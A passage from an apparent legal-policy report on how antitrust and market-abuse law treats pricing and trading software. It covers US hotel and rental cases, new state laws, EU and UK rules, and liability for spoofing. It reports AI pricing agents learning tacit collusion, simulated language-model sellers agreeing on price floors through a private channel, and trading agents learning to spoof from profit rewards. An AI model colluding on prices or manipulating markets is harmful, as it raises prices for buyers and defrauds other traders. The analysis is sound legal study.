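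The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that hotels' licences for Cendyn's software restrained competition. A licence obliges a hotel to pay and the vendor to provide the program, but it does not restrict how the hotel competes for guests. The court compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that several hotels hire. If the research shows that guests like to sleep late, all the hotels may start charging for late check-out, but each still has the same incentive to win guests from the others. A hotel could lawfully choose to use Cendyn even if it knew its competitors did.

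The court limited its ruling in three ways. It had no doubt that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. It noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, which the guests did not allege. And it left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control of its prices. The hotels in this case could reject any recommendation, so that question matters for agents that set prices without a person's approval.

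The comparison with market research is less convincing when a program sets most of a hotel's prices. Hotels that read a research report still work out their own responses, whereas a shared program can work out the response for all of them. Whether that weakens competition depends on what the program optimises and what data it uses, and the complaint contained little information about either.

### Casino-hotels in Atlantic City

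Eleven months later, on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit about casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they alleged that the software combined the hotels' private data.

According to the complaint, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy. Cendyn's program processed these figures together with the same data from competitors and returned a recommended price, which went straight into the hotel's booking system. Hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn reserved overrides for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it used them. The complaint also alleged that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying the same kind of data, and that the competitors knew the hotel was doing so too. A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid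 a "race to the bottom".

The Third Circuit gave particular weight to the hotels' behaviour as they lost guests. In 2022 they together rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019, at prices 25 per cent higher. An ordinary hotel might accept that trade-off, but a casino-hotel also loses the money the missing guests would have spent gambling. Casinos brought in about 72 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2017, and rooms only 11 per cent. The court could "think of no other explanation" for a hotel keeping its rooms expensive under these conditions than that it knew the others would not undercut it.

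There are other possible explanations. By the complaint's figures, the hotels' income from rooms rose by about 19 per cent (0.95 × 1.25 = 1.19), so the higher prices may have made up for at least some of the lost gambling income. US consumer prices also rose by about 14 per cent over those three years. The Las Vegas guests had also complained that hotels stopped trying to fill their rooms and started charging more for them, and the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm trying to maximise its profit. The Third Circuit did not have to decide which explanation was right, because at this stage a court assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible. The guests still have to prove how the software works and what the hotels knew.

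The hotels had also signed up at different times over fourteen years, and the trial court took this as evidence against a common plan. The Third Circuit thought the timing might be irrelevant, because software that adapts to new data could become a means of collusion long after a hotel adopted it. This reasoning could matter for learning agents in general, since an unlawful arrangement could then begin without any new decision to buy software. The law would still require an agreement, which the court inferred from allegations about what the hotels knew of each other's data and expected of each other's prices.

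### Do the two rulings conflict?

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, say the Supreme Court might have to resolve a potential conflict between the Third Circuit's decision and the earlier ruling in the Las Vegas case. The Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026, before the Third Circuit ruled.

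The rulings are fairly consistent once their different facts are considered. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among the hotels and never alleged that Cendyn pooled confidential data, whereas the Atlantic City guests alleged both. *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, calls the later ruling, in the Atlantic City case, the first by an appeals court to directly address what a complaint alleging algorithmic hub-and-spoke pricing must contain.

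The two courts differ in how suspicious they are of shared pricing software. The Ninth Circuit thought a 90 per cent acceptance rate could simply mean that hotels trusted the recommendations or found them convenient. The Third Circuit thought the same rate supported an inference of agreement. It adopted a test from a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission: if a man named Bob could not lawfully collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. But the court accepted that competitors may use the same spreadsheet formulas without conspiring.

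Neither ruling helps a customer whose suppliers use separate learning agents, because those suppliers have no common intermediary and only watch each other's public prices.

### The RealPage settlement

The same dispute arose over apartment rents. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the government never had to prove its case against it.

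The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate limits for running RealPage's software and for training it. When the software generates a rent, it may no longer use private data from other owners' properties. A narrow exception covers buildings with less than two years of their own data, but only for data from another metropolitan area. For training, RealPage may use other owners' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Even then, no model may distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and most must treat the whole country as one area. RealPage may use private rent figures to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer.

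These limits are meant to prevent a model from memorising a local market and reproducing a competitor's current rent from its weights. A ban on sharing data while the software runs would not have been enough to prevent this.

The settlement also changes features that could push rents upward. If the software limits how much a recommendation can rise in a day, it must apply the same percentage limit to decreases. Landlords who let the software accept its own recommendations must set the limits for automatic acceptance themselves. RealPage may not make it harder to override a recommendation, reward landlords for accepting one, or pay its staff for getting landlords to accept. At its user meetings, it may not host discussions of pricing strategies or of market trends based on private data.

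A monitor will check compliance for three years, with access to the code and to records of how RealPage trained its models. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). A clause in a July filing in the same case still refers to the formal entry of the RealPage judgment as a future event. That filing is the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge. WSOC-TV reported after the approval that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

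The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the Willow Bridge settlement, shows how the government found an agreement in these facts. Its first theory is that landlords unlawfully shared sensitive information with one another through RealPage. The second is that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its prices with those of other landlords by adopting the software knowing that this was the likely effect. This theory goes further because it relies on contracts between each landlord and the vendor. The settlements leave it untested, and it would probably face resistance in the Ninth Circuit, which refused to add up separate licences in this way.

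Both settlements allow software to use public information, including advertised rents. A landlord can therefore comply with every restriction on private data and still run an agent that learns to keep rents high by using competitors' advertisements.

### New laws in California and New York

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, through AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment applies to a "common pricing algorithm". Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which covers any methodology that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data, public or private, to recommend or influence a price.

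The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 16729* (2026) prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. The first rule keeps the mental element of conspiracy, a conscious commitment to a common plan. The second doesn't require a conspiracy or mention knowledge or intent, though coercion is rarely accidental. An early draft went much further and banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), but legislators removed that ban.

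AB 325 may have more effect on how cases begin. A complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and doesn't need to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal standard. The difference may be smaller in some federal courts, since the Third Circuit also required only plausibility in the Atlantic City case.

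New York's law covers only residential rents but prohibits more. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting prices, supply figures or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them, and recommending rents or other terms. A vendor may not use such software to facilitate an agreement between landlords not to compete, and a landlord may not set rents based on its recommendations. Both prohibitions apply only to those who act knowingly or with reckless disregard.

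Because the New York law covers recklessness, a landlord who ignores obvious signs that a program is coordinating rents could break it without having agreed on anything with another landlord. The definition also does not require the data to be private, so it might cover a landlord's own learning agent that gathers competitors' advertised rents. A court would have to decide whether reading an advertisement counts as collecting data "from" a landlord.

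### A message in a booking system

The leading EU case on shared software is the Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *Eturas*. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 its administrator sent a message through the system's internal mail telling the agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent. The system then cut larger discounts to 3 per cent, and agencies could offer more only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, some of which argued that they had never read the message.

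The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. With other consistent evidence, a national court could presume that the agency knew, but the agency could try to rebut this, for example by showing that it had not opened the message. An agency that knew of the cap and kept using the system could be taken to have tacitly accepted it, and so to have taken part in a concerted practice with the others. It could avoid this finding by publicly objecting, reporting the cap to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

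*Eturas* shows that a concerted practice requires little contact. The agencies did not need to talk to each other or reply to the message, but they did need to know of it. An agency that did not know of the message would not have infringed Article 101 just because its discounts had shrunk.

### Is a firm responsible for its software?

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm determined its prices, because the algorithm remains under the company's control, just as an employee or a consultant working under its direction does. The guidelines also warn that competitors can exchange sensitive information indirectly, for instance through a shared pricing tool. They add that algorithms can help competitors collude, since software can spot a price cut immediately and make retaliation more effective.

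In another 2016 ruling, *VM Remonts*, the Court of Justice had already limited when a firm is liable for a concerted practice carried out by an independent service provider. The firm is liable only if the provider was really working under its direction or control, if the firm knew of the anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. The last condition could become important for learning agents, because as more firms read about pricing software that colludes, it becomes harder for them to call such conduct unforeseeable.

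US law also holds companies responsible for what their staff do. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction under the Sherman Act even though the purchasing agent who made the illegal threats had acted against company instructions. If courts treated software like staff, a firm could not defend itself by showing that its prompt told the software not to collude.

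Attribution would decide some cases where language models talk to each other. When Anthropic gave its simulated sellers a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors. If real firms had deployed those agents, the messages would resemble the evidence in an ordinary cartel case, and the main question would be whether the agents' agreement counted as an agreement between the firms. Attribution matters much less when agents never communicate. It makes each firm responsible for its own prices, but two firms that set parallel prices without contact have broken no rule.

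### Dominance without an agreement

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, including one they hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, explain that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination, without an agreement or any corporate link between the firms.

The Commission looks at four factors. Firms must be able to reach a common view of how to coordinate. They must be able to see whether the others are keeping to it. They must face a credible deterrent against breaking away. Customers and outside competitors must be too weak to upset the arrangement.

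These are close to the conditions for a reward-punishment strategy in economics. The Commission doesn't require proof that anyone threatened or punished a rival, as long as a credible means of deterrence exists. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough. The "price low forever" rule from the two-seller game would therefore qualify, since the low price there was the competitive outcome. High prices caused by a learning failure should not qualify, because nothing deters a price cut that an agent hasn't discovered.

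Algorithms affect the first two factors. According to the Commission, algorithms from online platforms or other third parties may help firms coordinate despite differences in size or costs that normally make coordination harder. Artificial intelligence may also let firms see competitors' conduct in markets that would otherwise be opaque. The Commission admits that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but says in a footnote that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* notes that the Commission expanded this chapter in the final version.

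Holding a dominant position is lawful, so an authority must also find an abuse, and these guidelines cover only abuses that exclude competitors. If two agents learned to slash prices whenever a third seller entered the market, that might qualify. The Commission would not usually have to prove that anyone intended to exclude the newcomer, because abuse is an objective concept, though one form of predatory pricing still requires proof of intent. But two agents that merely keep prices high do not exclude competitors, and may even attract new ones.

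High prices can themselves be an abuse if they are excessive and unfair, but authorities seldom bring such cases, and usually over much larger margins than those of the Q-learning sellers of 2020. Those sellers often charged 78 per cent more than cost, while the competitive price was 47 per cent above cost. In the Commission's case against the drug maker Aspen, which ended with price cuts in 2021, prices had exceeded costs by almost 300 per cent on average.

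### The United Kingdom

The UK counterpart to Article 101 also depends on an agreement or a concerted practice. In a 2018 working paper on pricing algorithms, the CMA considered hub-and-spoke arrangements a more immediate risk than agents that learn to collude by themselves.

The CMA can also investigate a whole market and, if some feature of that market harms competition, order changes even if no firm has broken the law. Its predecessor used this power against suspected tacit coordination among British cement producers. In 2014 it ordered the largest producer to sell a plant, restricted the publication of recent industry data, and stopped producers from sending customers general letters announcing price increases.

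The table summarises how far each rule reaches. "Separate agents" means agents that firms run independently and that never communicate.

| Rule | Software running a cartel | Rivals sharing one vendor | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Third Circuit | Yes | If the facts suggest a common plan, such as pooled private data | No |
| Sherman Act, Ninth Circuit | Yes | Not for separate licences alone | No |
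| RealPage settlement | Binds RealPage only | Limits the use of private data | No |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, if two or more firms use the software | With conspiracy or coercion | No |
| New York's rent law | Yes, for rents | Yes, if knowing or reckless | Possibly, for rents |
| Article 101 | Yes | If firms knew of the coordination or could foresee it | No |
| Article 102 | With dominance and an abuse | With dominance and an abuse | With dominance and an abuse |
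| UK market investigation | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### Two sellers who never spoke

Suppose two online shops are the only sellers of a certain kind of headphones. The headphones cost €100 to supply, and the competitive price is €147. Each shop buys pricing software from a different company, tells it to maximise the shop's own profit, and lets it learn from public prices. Over a year, both prices rise to €178. When one shop's software lowers its price, the other's quickly does the same, and both prices then climb back. The managers have never had any contact.

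A customer who sued under the Sherman Act could show parallel prices and a motive, since every seller likes higher prices. The customer could also show that neither shop undercut the other, but this doesn't suggest an agreement, because in a market with two sellers each has reason to fear retaliation. The Third Circuit noted that the first two plus factors may merely describe how such markets work. Without any communication or shared data, the case would almost certainly fail.

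The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. It used this power against makers of a petrol additive, alleging that their similar practices kept prices up, but an appeals court overturned its order in 1984. The court required either evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of any independent business reason for the conduct. Shop A bought software to earn more from its headphones, which is an ordinary business reason.

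AB 325 would not apply either, because the shops use different programs. If both had bought the same program, it could count as a common pricing algorithm because it uses competitors' public prices, but there would still be no conspiracy or coercion. In the EU, a claim under Article 101 would fail because the shops had no contact with each other. Under Article 102, the Commission might find that A and B are collectively dominant, provided the retaliation deters price cuts and no other product keeps their prices in check. It would then have to show an abuse, and a price of €178 might not be excessive enough to count as one.

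Suppose that A's manager studies the software's records, realises that it punishes B's price cuts, and decides to leave it running. The manager then knows as much as a petrol station owner who expects a price cut to start a price war, and conscious parallelism remains lawful. If the manager writes to B, "Our software won't undercut your prices if yours doesn't undercut ours," and B's manager agrees, they have formed a cartel, even if prices stay the same.

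### Prohibiting a learned strategy

In a 2019 article, Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms outright. Harrington argues that courts look for communication because they can't observe a manager's strategy. A manager asked under oath whether a price cut would have started a price war can deny it. But a program's strategy is in its code, so investigators can read it, or feed the program various prices and record the prices it sets in response. The law could then make the strategy itself illegal, even if there was no agreement.

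Harrington proposes using experiments to identify which strategies to prohibit. Researchers would train agents in simulated markets and separate the runs that ended in collusion from those that ended in competition. They would look for properties common in the collusive runs and rare in the competitive ones, then train new agents without those properties to see whether prices fell and whether anything useful was lost. A firm would be liable if its software had a prohibited property, regardless of what the firm intended.

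This answers Turner's objection about remedies, because a court can order a firm to remove a rule from a program even though it can't order a person to forget what a competitor charges. The difficulty is finding a property that identifies collusion reliably enough. Suppose that 80 per cent of colluding pairs have some property, that only 5 per cent of competing pairs have it, and that one pair in 20 colludes. Among 1,000 pairs, a test for that property would flag 40 of the 50 that collude and about 48 of the 950 that compete, so more than half of the flagged pairs would be innocent.

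The most obvious rule, a ban on cutting prices in response to a rival's price cut, would forbid ordinary competition. In the 2020 experiment, the sellers' response to a deep cut was almost exactly the best reply for a seller that cared only about current profit. Banning only cuts deeper than the best reply would be more accurate, but the authority would have to know the demand for the product, which firms themselves only estimate.

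A ban on punishment would also miss some high prices. In work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, two sellers kept prices high even though one never responded to the other. An agent that keeps learning may also acquire a forbidden strategy after passing a test, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the technical audits used to enforce it.

### Extending responsibility to silent agents

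Attribution alone doesn't create an agreement, but a stronger version of attribution would treat two agents' learned coordination as an agreement between their firms, without requiring proof that a manager knew. Supporters can point out that the firms chose the software, set its objective and kept the profits, and that they can monitor it more easily than customers can. If firms could escape liability by not monitoring their software, they would have a reason to leave it unmonitored.

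One objection to the rule is that it would punish a firm for using software to do what a person may lawfully do. A shopkeeper who watches a rival's prices and avoids a price war commits no offence, and it is not obvious why a firm that uses a program to do the same should. One reply is that software can watch every rival constantly and react within minutes, so it might sustain high prices in markets where people would fail to. The evidence for that is mixed, since people in Werner's three-seller markets charged prices as high as the algorithms' once they had some practice.

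The rule would also need a definition of coordination, which again raises the problem of telling punishment from competition. Strict liability also fits poorly with criminal law, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust offences require intent. Intent is also an issue in the law on financial manipulation. A milder civil rule, based on negligence, would hold a firm liable if it ignored warning signs or failed to take reasonable precautions, much like the test in *VM Remonts* of what a firm could have foreseen. Firms would then need to know which precautions are reasonable, and researchers have not settled this.

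### Changing the market without blaming anyone

The remaining proposal is to extend powers like those the UK uses in market investigations. In 2023, Germany gave its competition authority a similar power to impose remedies after a sector inquiry without proving an infringement. An authority could, for example, limit how often shops A and B change their prices, without deciding whether their software "agreed" or merely failed to learn.

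This approach suits the evidence on learning agents better than a search for fault does, because high prices harm buyers whatever the cause. The usual objection is that it lets officials redesign a market in which every firm has obeyed the law, based on predictions that may be wrong. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause could fail, or even raise prices. If two agents charged high prices because they had missed a profitable price cut, hiding past prices from them would not fix the problem.

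Firms would also have little to lose by waiting for an investigation, because they would pay no fine and owe customers no damages for the period before it. The British cement inquiry took about two years, long enough for a program that reprices every hour to set more than 17,000 prices.

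## Market-abuse law when no one intended to manipulate

The lack of an agreement protects pricing agents that don't communicate, but it doesn't protect a trading agent, because a firm can manipulate a market alone. There may be no guilty mind, however, and most US manipulation offences require scienter, meaning that somebody intended to mislead or, for some offences, recklessly ignored the risk. EU and UK regulators can usually act if a firm's orders gave false signals, and need to prove intent mainly in criminal cases.

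### What a US trader must have had in mind

In 2010 Congress explicitly banned spoofing on futures markets. The Commodity Exchange Act defines it as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The same amendment banned two other practices. According to *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one is disrupting the closing period, either intentionally or recklessly. The other is buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest bid, which is illegal even if the trader does it unknowingly. Congress therefore required intent for spoofing but not for the other two practices.

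| US rule | Required state of mind |
|---|---|
| Spoofing in futures | Intent, when placing the order, to cancel it before it executes |
| Disrupting the close of a futures market | Intent or recklessness |
| Manipulating a commodity price | Specific intent to create an artificial price |
| Fraud or manipulation in commodities (CFTC Rule 180.1) | Intent or recklessness |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Intent; appeals courts also accept recklessness in civil cases |
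| Fraud in selling securities (two of the three clauses of section 17(a)) | Negligence, in civil cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

The last two rows rest on Supreme Court rulings. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Court held that Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that negligence is not enough. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), it let the SEC enforce two clauses of section 17(a) without proving scienter. One of those clauses covers any practice that operates as a fraud on buyers, so it might apply to a learned policy that misleads people into buying shares. Criminal cases still require a wilful violation.

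To prove manipulation of a commodity price, the CFTC has to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the accused caused the artificial price, and that the accused specifically intended to do so. The first three are facts about a market, so an agent that learned to push up a benchmark, as in the experiment by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, could satisfy them without any person having intended to manipulate the price.

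### How prosecutors proved a program's purpose

A jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing and fraud in 2015, and the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) upheld the conviction. Coscia had traded for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs that a developer, Jeremiah Park, wrote at his request. In one copper trade, the software placed a small sell order above the market price, then large buy orders at prices that rose towards it. Once the small order executed, the software did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back at a lower price. The cycle took about two thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times, and was later sentenced to three years in prison.

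Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Park testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The code fitted that request, because it cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when one of them began to execute, or when the small order had executed in full. These conditions left a large order almost no chance of executing in full.

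The trading records supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones were. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders anyway. The court answered that the law depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Coscia never wanted his large orders to execute, whereas a trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants that order to execute, even though it is cancelled unless it can be filled completely at once.

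If Coscia had used an agent like Byrd's, which learned to spoof from a reward for profit, no developer could have testified about a decoy, and the code would have contained estimated values instead of a rule for cancelling. Investigators would still have had the execution rates, and could even have worked out when the agent cancels orders by testing its policy in different market situations. In the actual case, the jury could use such evidence against Coscia because he had ordered the design. With a learned policy, the same evidence would show what the policy does, but prosecutors would still have to show that some person knew about it and wanted it.

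US criminal law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge when defendants believe that something is highly probable and take steps to avoid confirming it. That could cover a manager who switches off surveillance after a week of suspicious trading, but not one who never suspected anything. It is less clear whether deliberate ignorance can also substitute for a specific intent to cancel orders.

The US definition has another gap, which would exist even if a person had written the policy. In Cartea and colleagues' Amazon example, the agent was better off if its misleading order executed. Someone could place such an order without intending to cancel it, so prosecutors would have to rely on the fraud rules instead.

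### False signals in EU and UK law

Article 12 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), covers misleading signals and orders that hold a price at an artificial level. It expressly includes algorithmic strategies and the cancellation of orders. For instance, an algorithm can manipulate by making genuine orders harder to identify, or by starting or worsening a trend. None of these provisions mentions the trader's intentions.

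Other parts of the article do have a mental element. People who spread false information, or submit false figures for a benchmark, are liable only if they knew or ought to have known that the information or figures were false. But the article also bans "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", with no such condition. An agent that moves a benchmark by overpaying for shares would fall under this ban.

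A firm accused of giving misleading signals has a defence if it can establish that it both had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators have formally accepted. Few such practices exist, so most honest traders must rely on their orders not being misleading. An annex to the EU regulation lists warning signs, including orders that change the appearance of the order book and are removed before execution. Under the regulation, these signs do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

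It is hard to judge whether an order misleads without considering its purpose. Coscia's large orders were real, and other traders sometimes traded against them. They misled people because they suggested a wish to trade that Coscia did not have. An authority could make the same point about a learned policy from its behaviour, without deciding whether software can have intentions. It could show, for example, that the agent posts large buy orders mainly when it has shares to sell, and withdraws them as soon as they are likely to execute.

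The UK kept the regulation, with amendments, when it left the EU. English courts had already accepted liability without a manipulative purpose in *Winterflood Securities v. Financial Services Authority* (2010), which was decided under an earlier law.

Intent matters more when people face prison. A 2014 EU directive requires the member states it binds to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. In the UK, a person who creates a misleading impression of a market can face up to ten years in prison, but only if they meant to create that impression. If they did, recklessness about whether it was false can be enough. National law can also require fault for lesser penalties. Germany, for instance, fines manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly careless.

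### Duties to test, supervise and stop

A firm can also break the law by failing to control its software, even if the software has misled nobody. The EU's MiFID II directive and a technical standard, RTS 6, require firms to test trading algorithms, monitor them in real time, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately. The UK has similar rules.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, applies these duties to learning systems. It advises firms to consider retesting after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms that buy an algorithm remain fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. They must also be able to explain how AI affects its decisions. The EU's AI Act adds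 few obligations here because it does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk.

Many of these controls work better against a runaway program than against a spoofer. Before an order reaches the market, the firm's systems must block it if it exceeds limits on price, value or volume, but a spoofing sequence can stay within all of them. RTS 6 also requires automated surveillance for market abuse, which could catch such a sequence if the surveillance can detect patterns that no person designed.

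US regulators can likewise punish firms for poor controls without proving intent. In 2013 Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle SEC charges after faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The SEC relied on a rule that requires brokers with market access to control their risks. The CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise their business diligently, but not every proprietary trading firm has to register.

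### One learned policy under both systems

Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximise trading profit and runs it on a futures exchange in Chicago and a stock exchange in Amsterdam. When the agent has something to sell, it posts a large buy order, sells to the traders who react, and cancels the buy order. Nobody at the firm notices for a month. Then the head of the trading desk reads a surveillance report that describes the pattern, but leaves the agent running for another month.

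US charges of spoofing or price manipulation covering the first month would probably fail because no person had the required intent. The CFTC could try Rule 180.1, arguing that the firm was reckless to release a profit-seeking agent without checking whether it spoofed. That argument would be much stronger against a firm that had read the published warnings and tested nothing than against one whose reasonable tests missed the pattern. The Chicago exchange could also use its own rules, which prohibit reckless disregard for an order's adverse effect on orderly trading.

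In the second month, the desk head knows what will happen to the large orders before the agent sends them. The defence could argue that knowledge is not intent, and that the agent cancels only under certain conditions. Coscia's programs also had conditions, and the court still found enough evidence of intent. It is less certain whether knowledge is enough, but a jury could infer intent from the decision to keep the agent running for profit. In competition law, by contrast, a manager who discovers that a pricing agent punishes rivals may lawfully leave it running.

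The Dutch regulator could find that the firm manipulated the market in both months, because its orders gave a false impression of demand. Dutch law rules out a fine when an offender is not to blame at all, so careful testing could still help the firm avoid a fine for the first month. Article 12 also applies to individuals who take part in the decision to carry out the conduct, which describes the desk head in the second month better than the engineers in the first. A criminal case for intentional manipulation would also have to focus on the second month.

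### What supervisors have said

In 2023 the Dutch regulator AFM thought it likely that a reinforcement-learning trader would learn to manipulate if manipulation was profitable and other algorithms were susceptible to it. None of the firms it surveyed used reinforcement learning, although 80 to 100 per cent of their algorithms for shares and futures included some machine learning. The firms argued that supervisors should judge an algorithm by its orders, not by how it arrives at them. The AFM also wanted the orders explained, so that it could tell whether disruptive behaviour was legitimate. The firms' position would not necessarily help them under Article 12, because if only the orders matter, it is irrelevant that nobody intended to mislead.

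The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) describes how an agent could learn spoofing without any bad intent, and holds firms fully accountable for the results. The AFM wants firms to show that safeguards still work after retraining, and to record model versions, changes to the objective and human interventions. It also proposes that every agent able to place or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Agents created by another agent would inherit that agent's regulatory status. This establishes who is responsible, but not what a US prosecutor would have to prove about that person's state of mind.

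In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that collusion or manipulation might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". It added that models might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It pointed to existing conduct rules and the UK regime that makes senior managers individually accountable. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden has told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank is running tests to understand AI's risks, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

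The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has emphasised supervision. "Legislation will never keep up," according to the FCA speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. The FCA is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets. Corporate Adviser reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, expects agents to take on trading work and insists that accountability must remain clear. The law firm Reed Smith lists algorithmic trading controls and the use of AI in decisions among the FCA's areas of scrutiny for 2026.

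Another speech, the FCA's *Composing the future*, says that AI amplifies existing risks and does not introduce new ones. That claim is easier to defend in the UK, where a regulator can act on misleading orders without proving intent, than in the US, where unintended manipulation may not count as spoofing.

In the US, CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies whether they build AI systems or buy them. The brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that badly designed rewards could lead AI agents to make decisions that harm investors or markets. Neither document changes the intent required for spoofing.

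These warnings mostly concern future systems. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the industry standards body FMSB, describes advanced AI in financial markets as being at a relatively early stage. The AFM said in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread.

### Liability without intent

The smallest change to US law would make recklessness enough for spoofing, as it already is for disrupting trading at the close. A firm takes a well-publicised risk if it rewards an agent only for profit, lets it post and cancel orders, and never checks for spoofing. But recklessness usually depends on what somebody knew or must have known, so a firm whose staff discussed the danger could be more exposed to liability than one whose staff never thought about it. Ordinary cancellations would carry little legal risk for honest traders, but they might become reluctant to put doubts about a model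 in writing.

A negligence standard doesn't reward ignorance, because it compares the firm with a reasonably careful one. Investigators could look at test results, retraining records and unanswered alerts, and a failure to supervise would be enough for liability. But nobody has settled what reasonable testing for learned manipulation involves, and a pattern that was hard to find in advance may look obvious in court. Large firms could afford extensive tests and records, but a small, honest market maker might have to pay for tests it doesn't need or give up learning agents.

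Strict liability would make the firm pay for its agent's manipulation however careful it had been. This would give the firm a reason to look for manipulation that outsiders would miss, but the size of the penalty matters. Suppose an agent earns $100,000 by spoofing and costs other traders $120,000, and the authorities catch one case in four. A firm that only has to compensate the victims when caught expects to pay $30,000, so it still profits. For the expected payment to match the harm, the penalty would have to be four times the harm, or $480,000. Such a penalty is hard to justify for a firm that did everything it could to prevent the manipulation. Honest firms that feared accidental violations might also post fewer orders, which would make trading more expensive for everyone.

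A standard based on effects changes what counts as manipulation, and could be combined with any of these rules about fault. Its main attraction is that other traders lose the same amount whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. But honest orders can have the same effect. Suppose a market maker posts a large buy order, other traders buy in response, and the market maker then cancels because of bad news. Those traders lose money as they would after a spoof. The two cases can be told apart only over many orders, because a spoofer's cancellations tend to follow its own sales, while an honest trader's tend to follow news. A rule that judged each order separately would therefore put honest firms that cancel most of their orders at risk. Requiring a repeated pattern would protect them better, but would miss brief episodes of spoofing.

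A legislature could also require different levels of fault for different sanctions. A firm might have to give up the profits from a spoofing policy its agent learned even if the firm was blameless, but pay a fine only if it was negligent. Prison would be reserved for people who intended the deception. A blameless firm would then lose only what its agent gained by misleading others, plus the cost of defending itself.

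## Objectives, learning rules and market rules that prevent collusion

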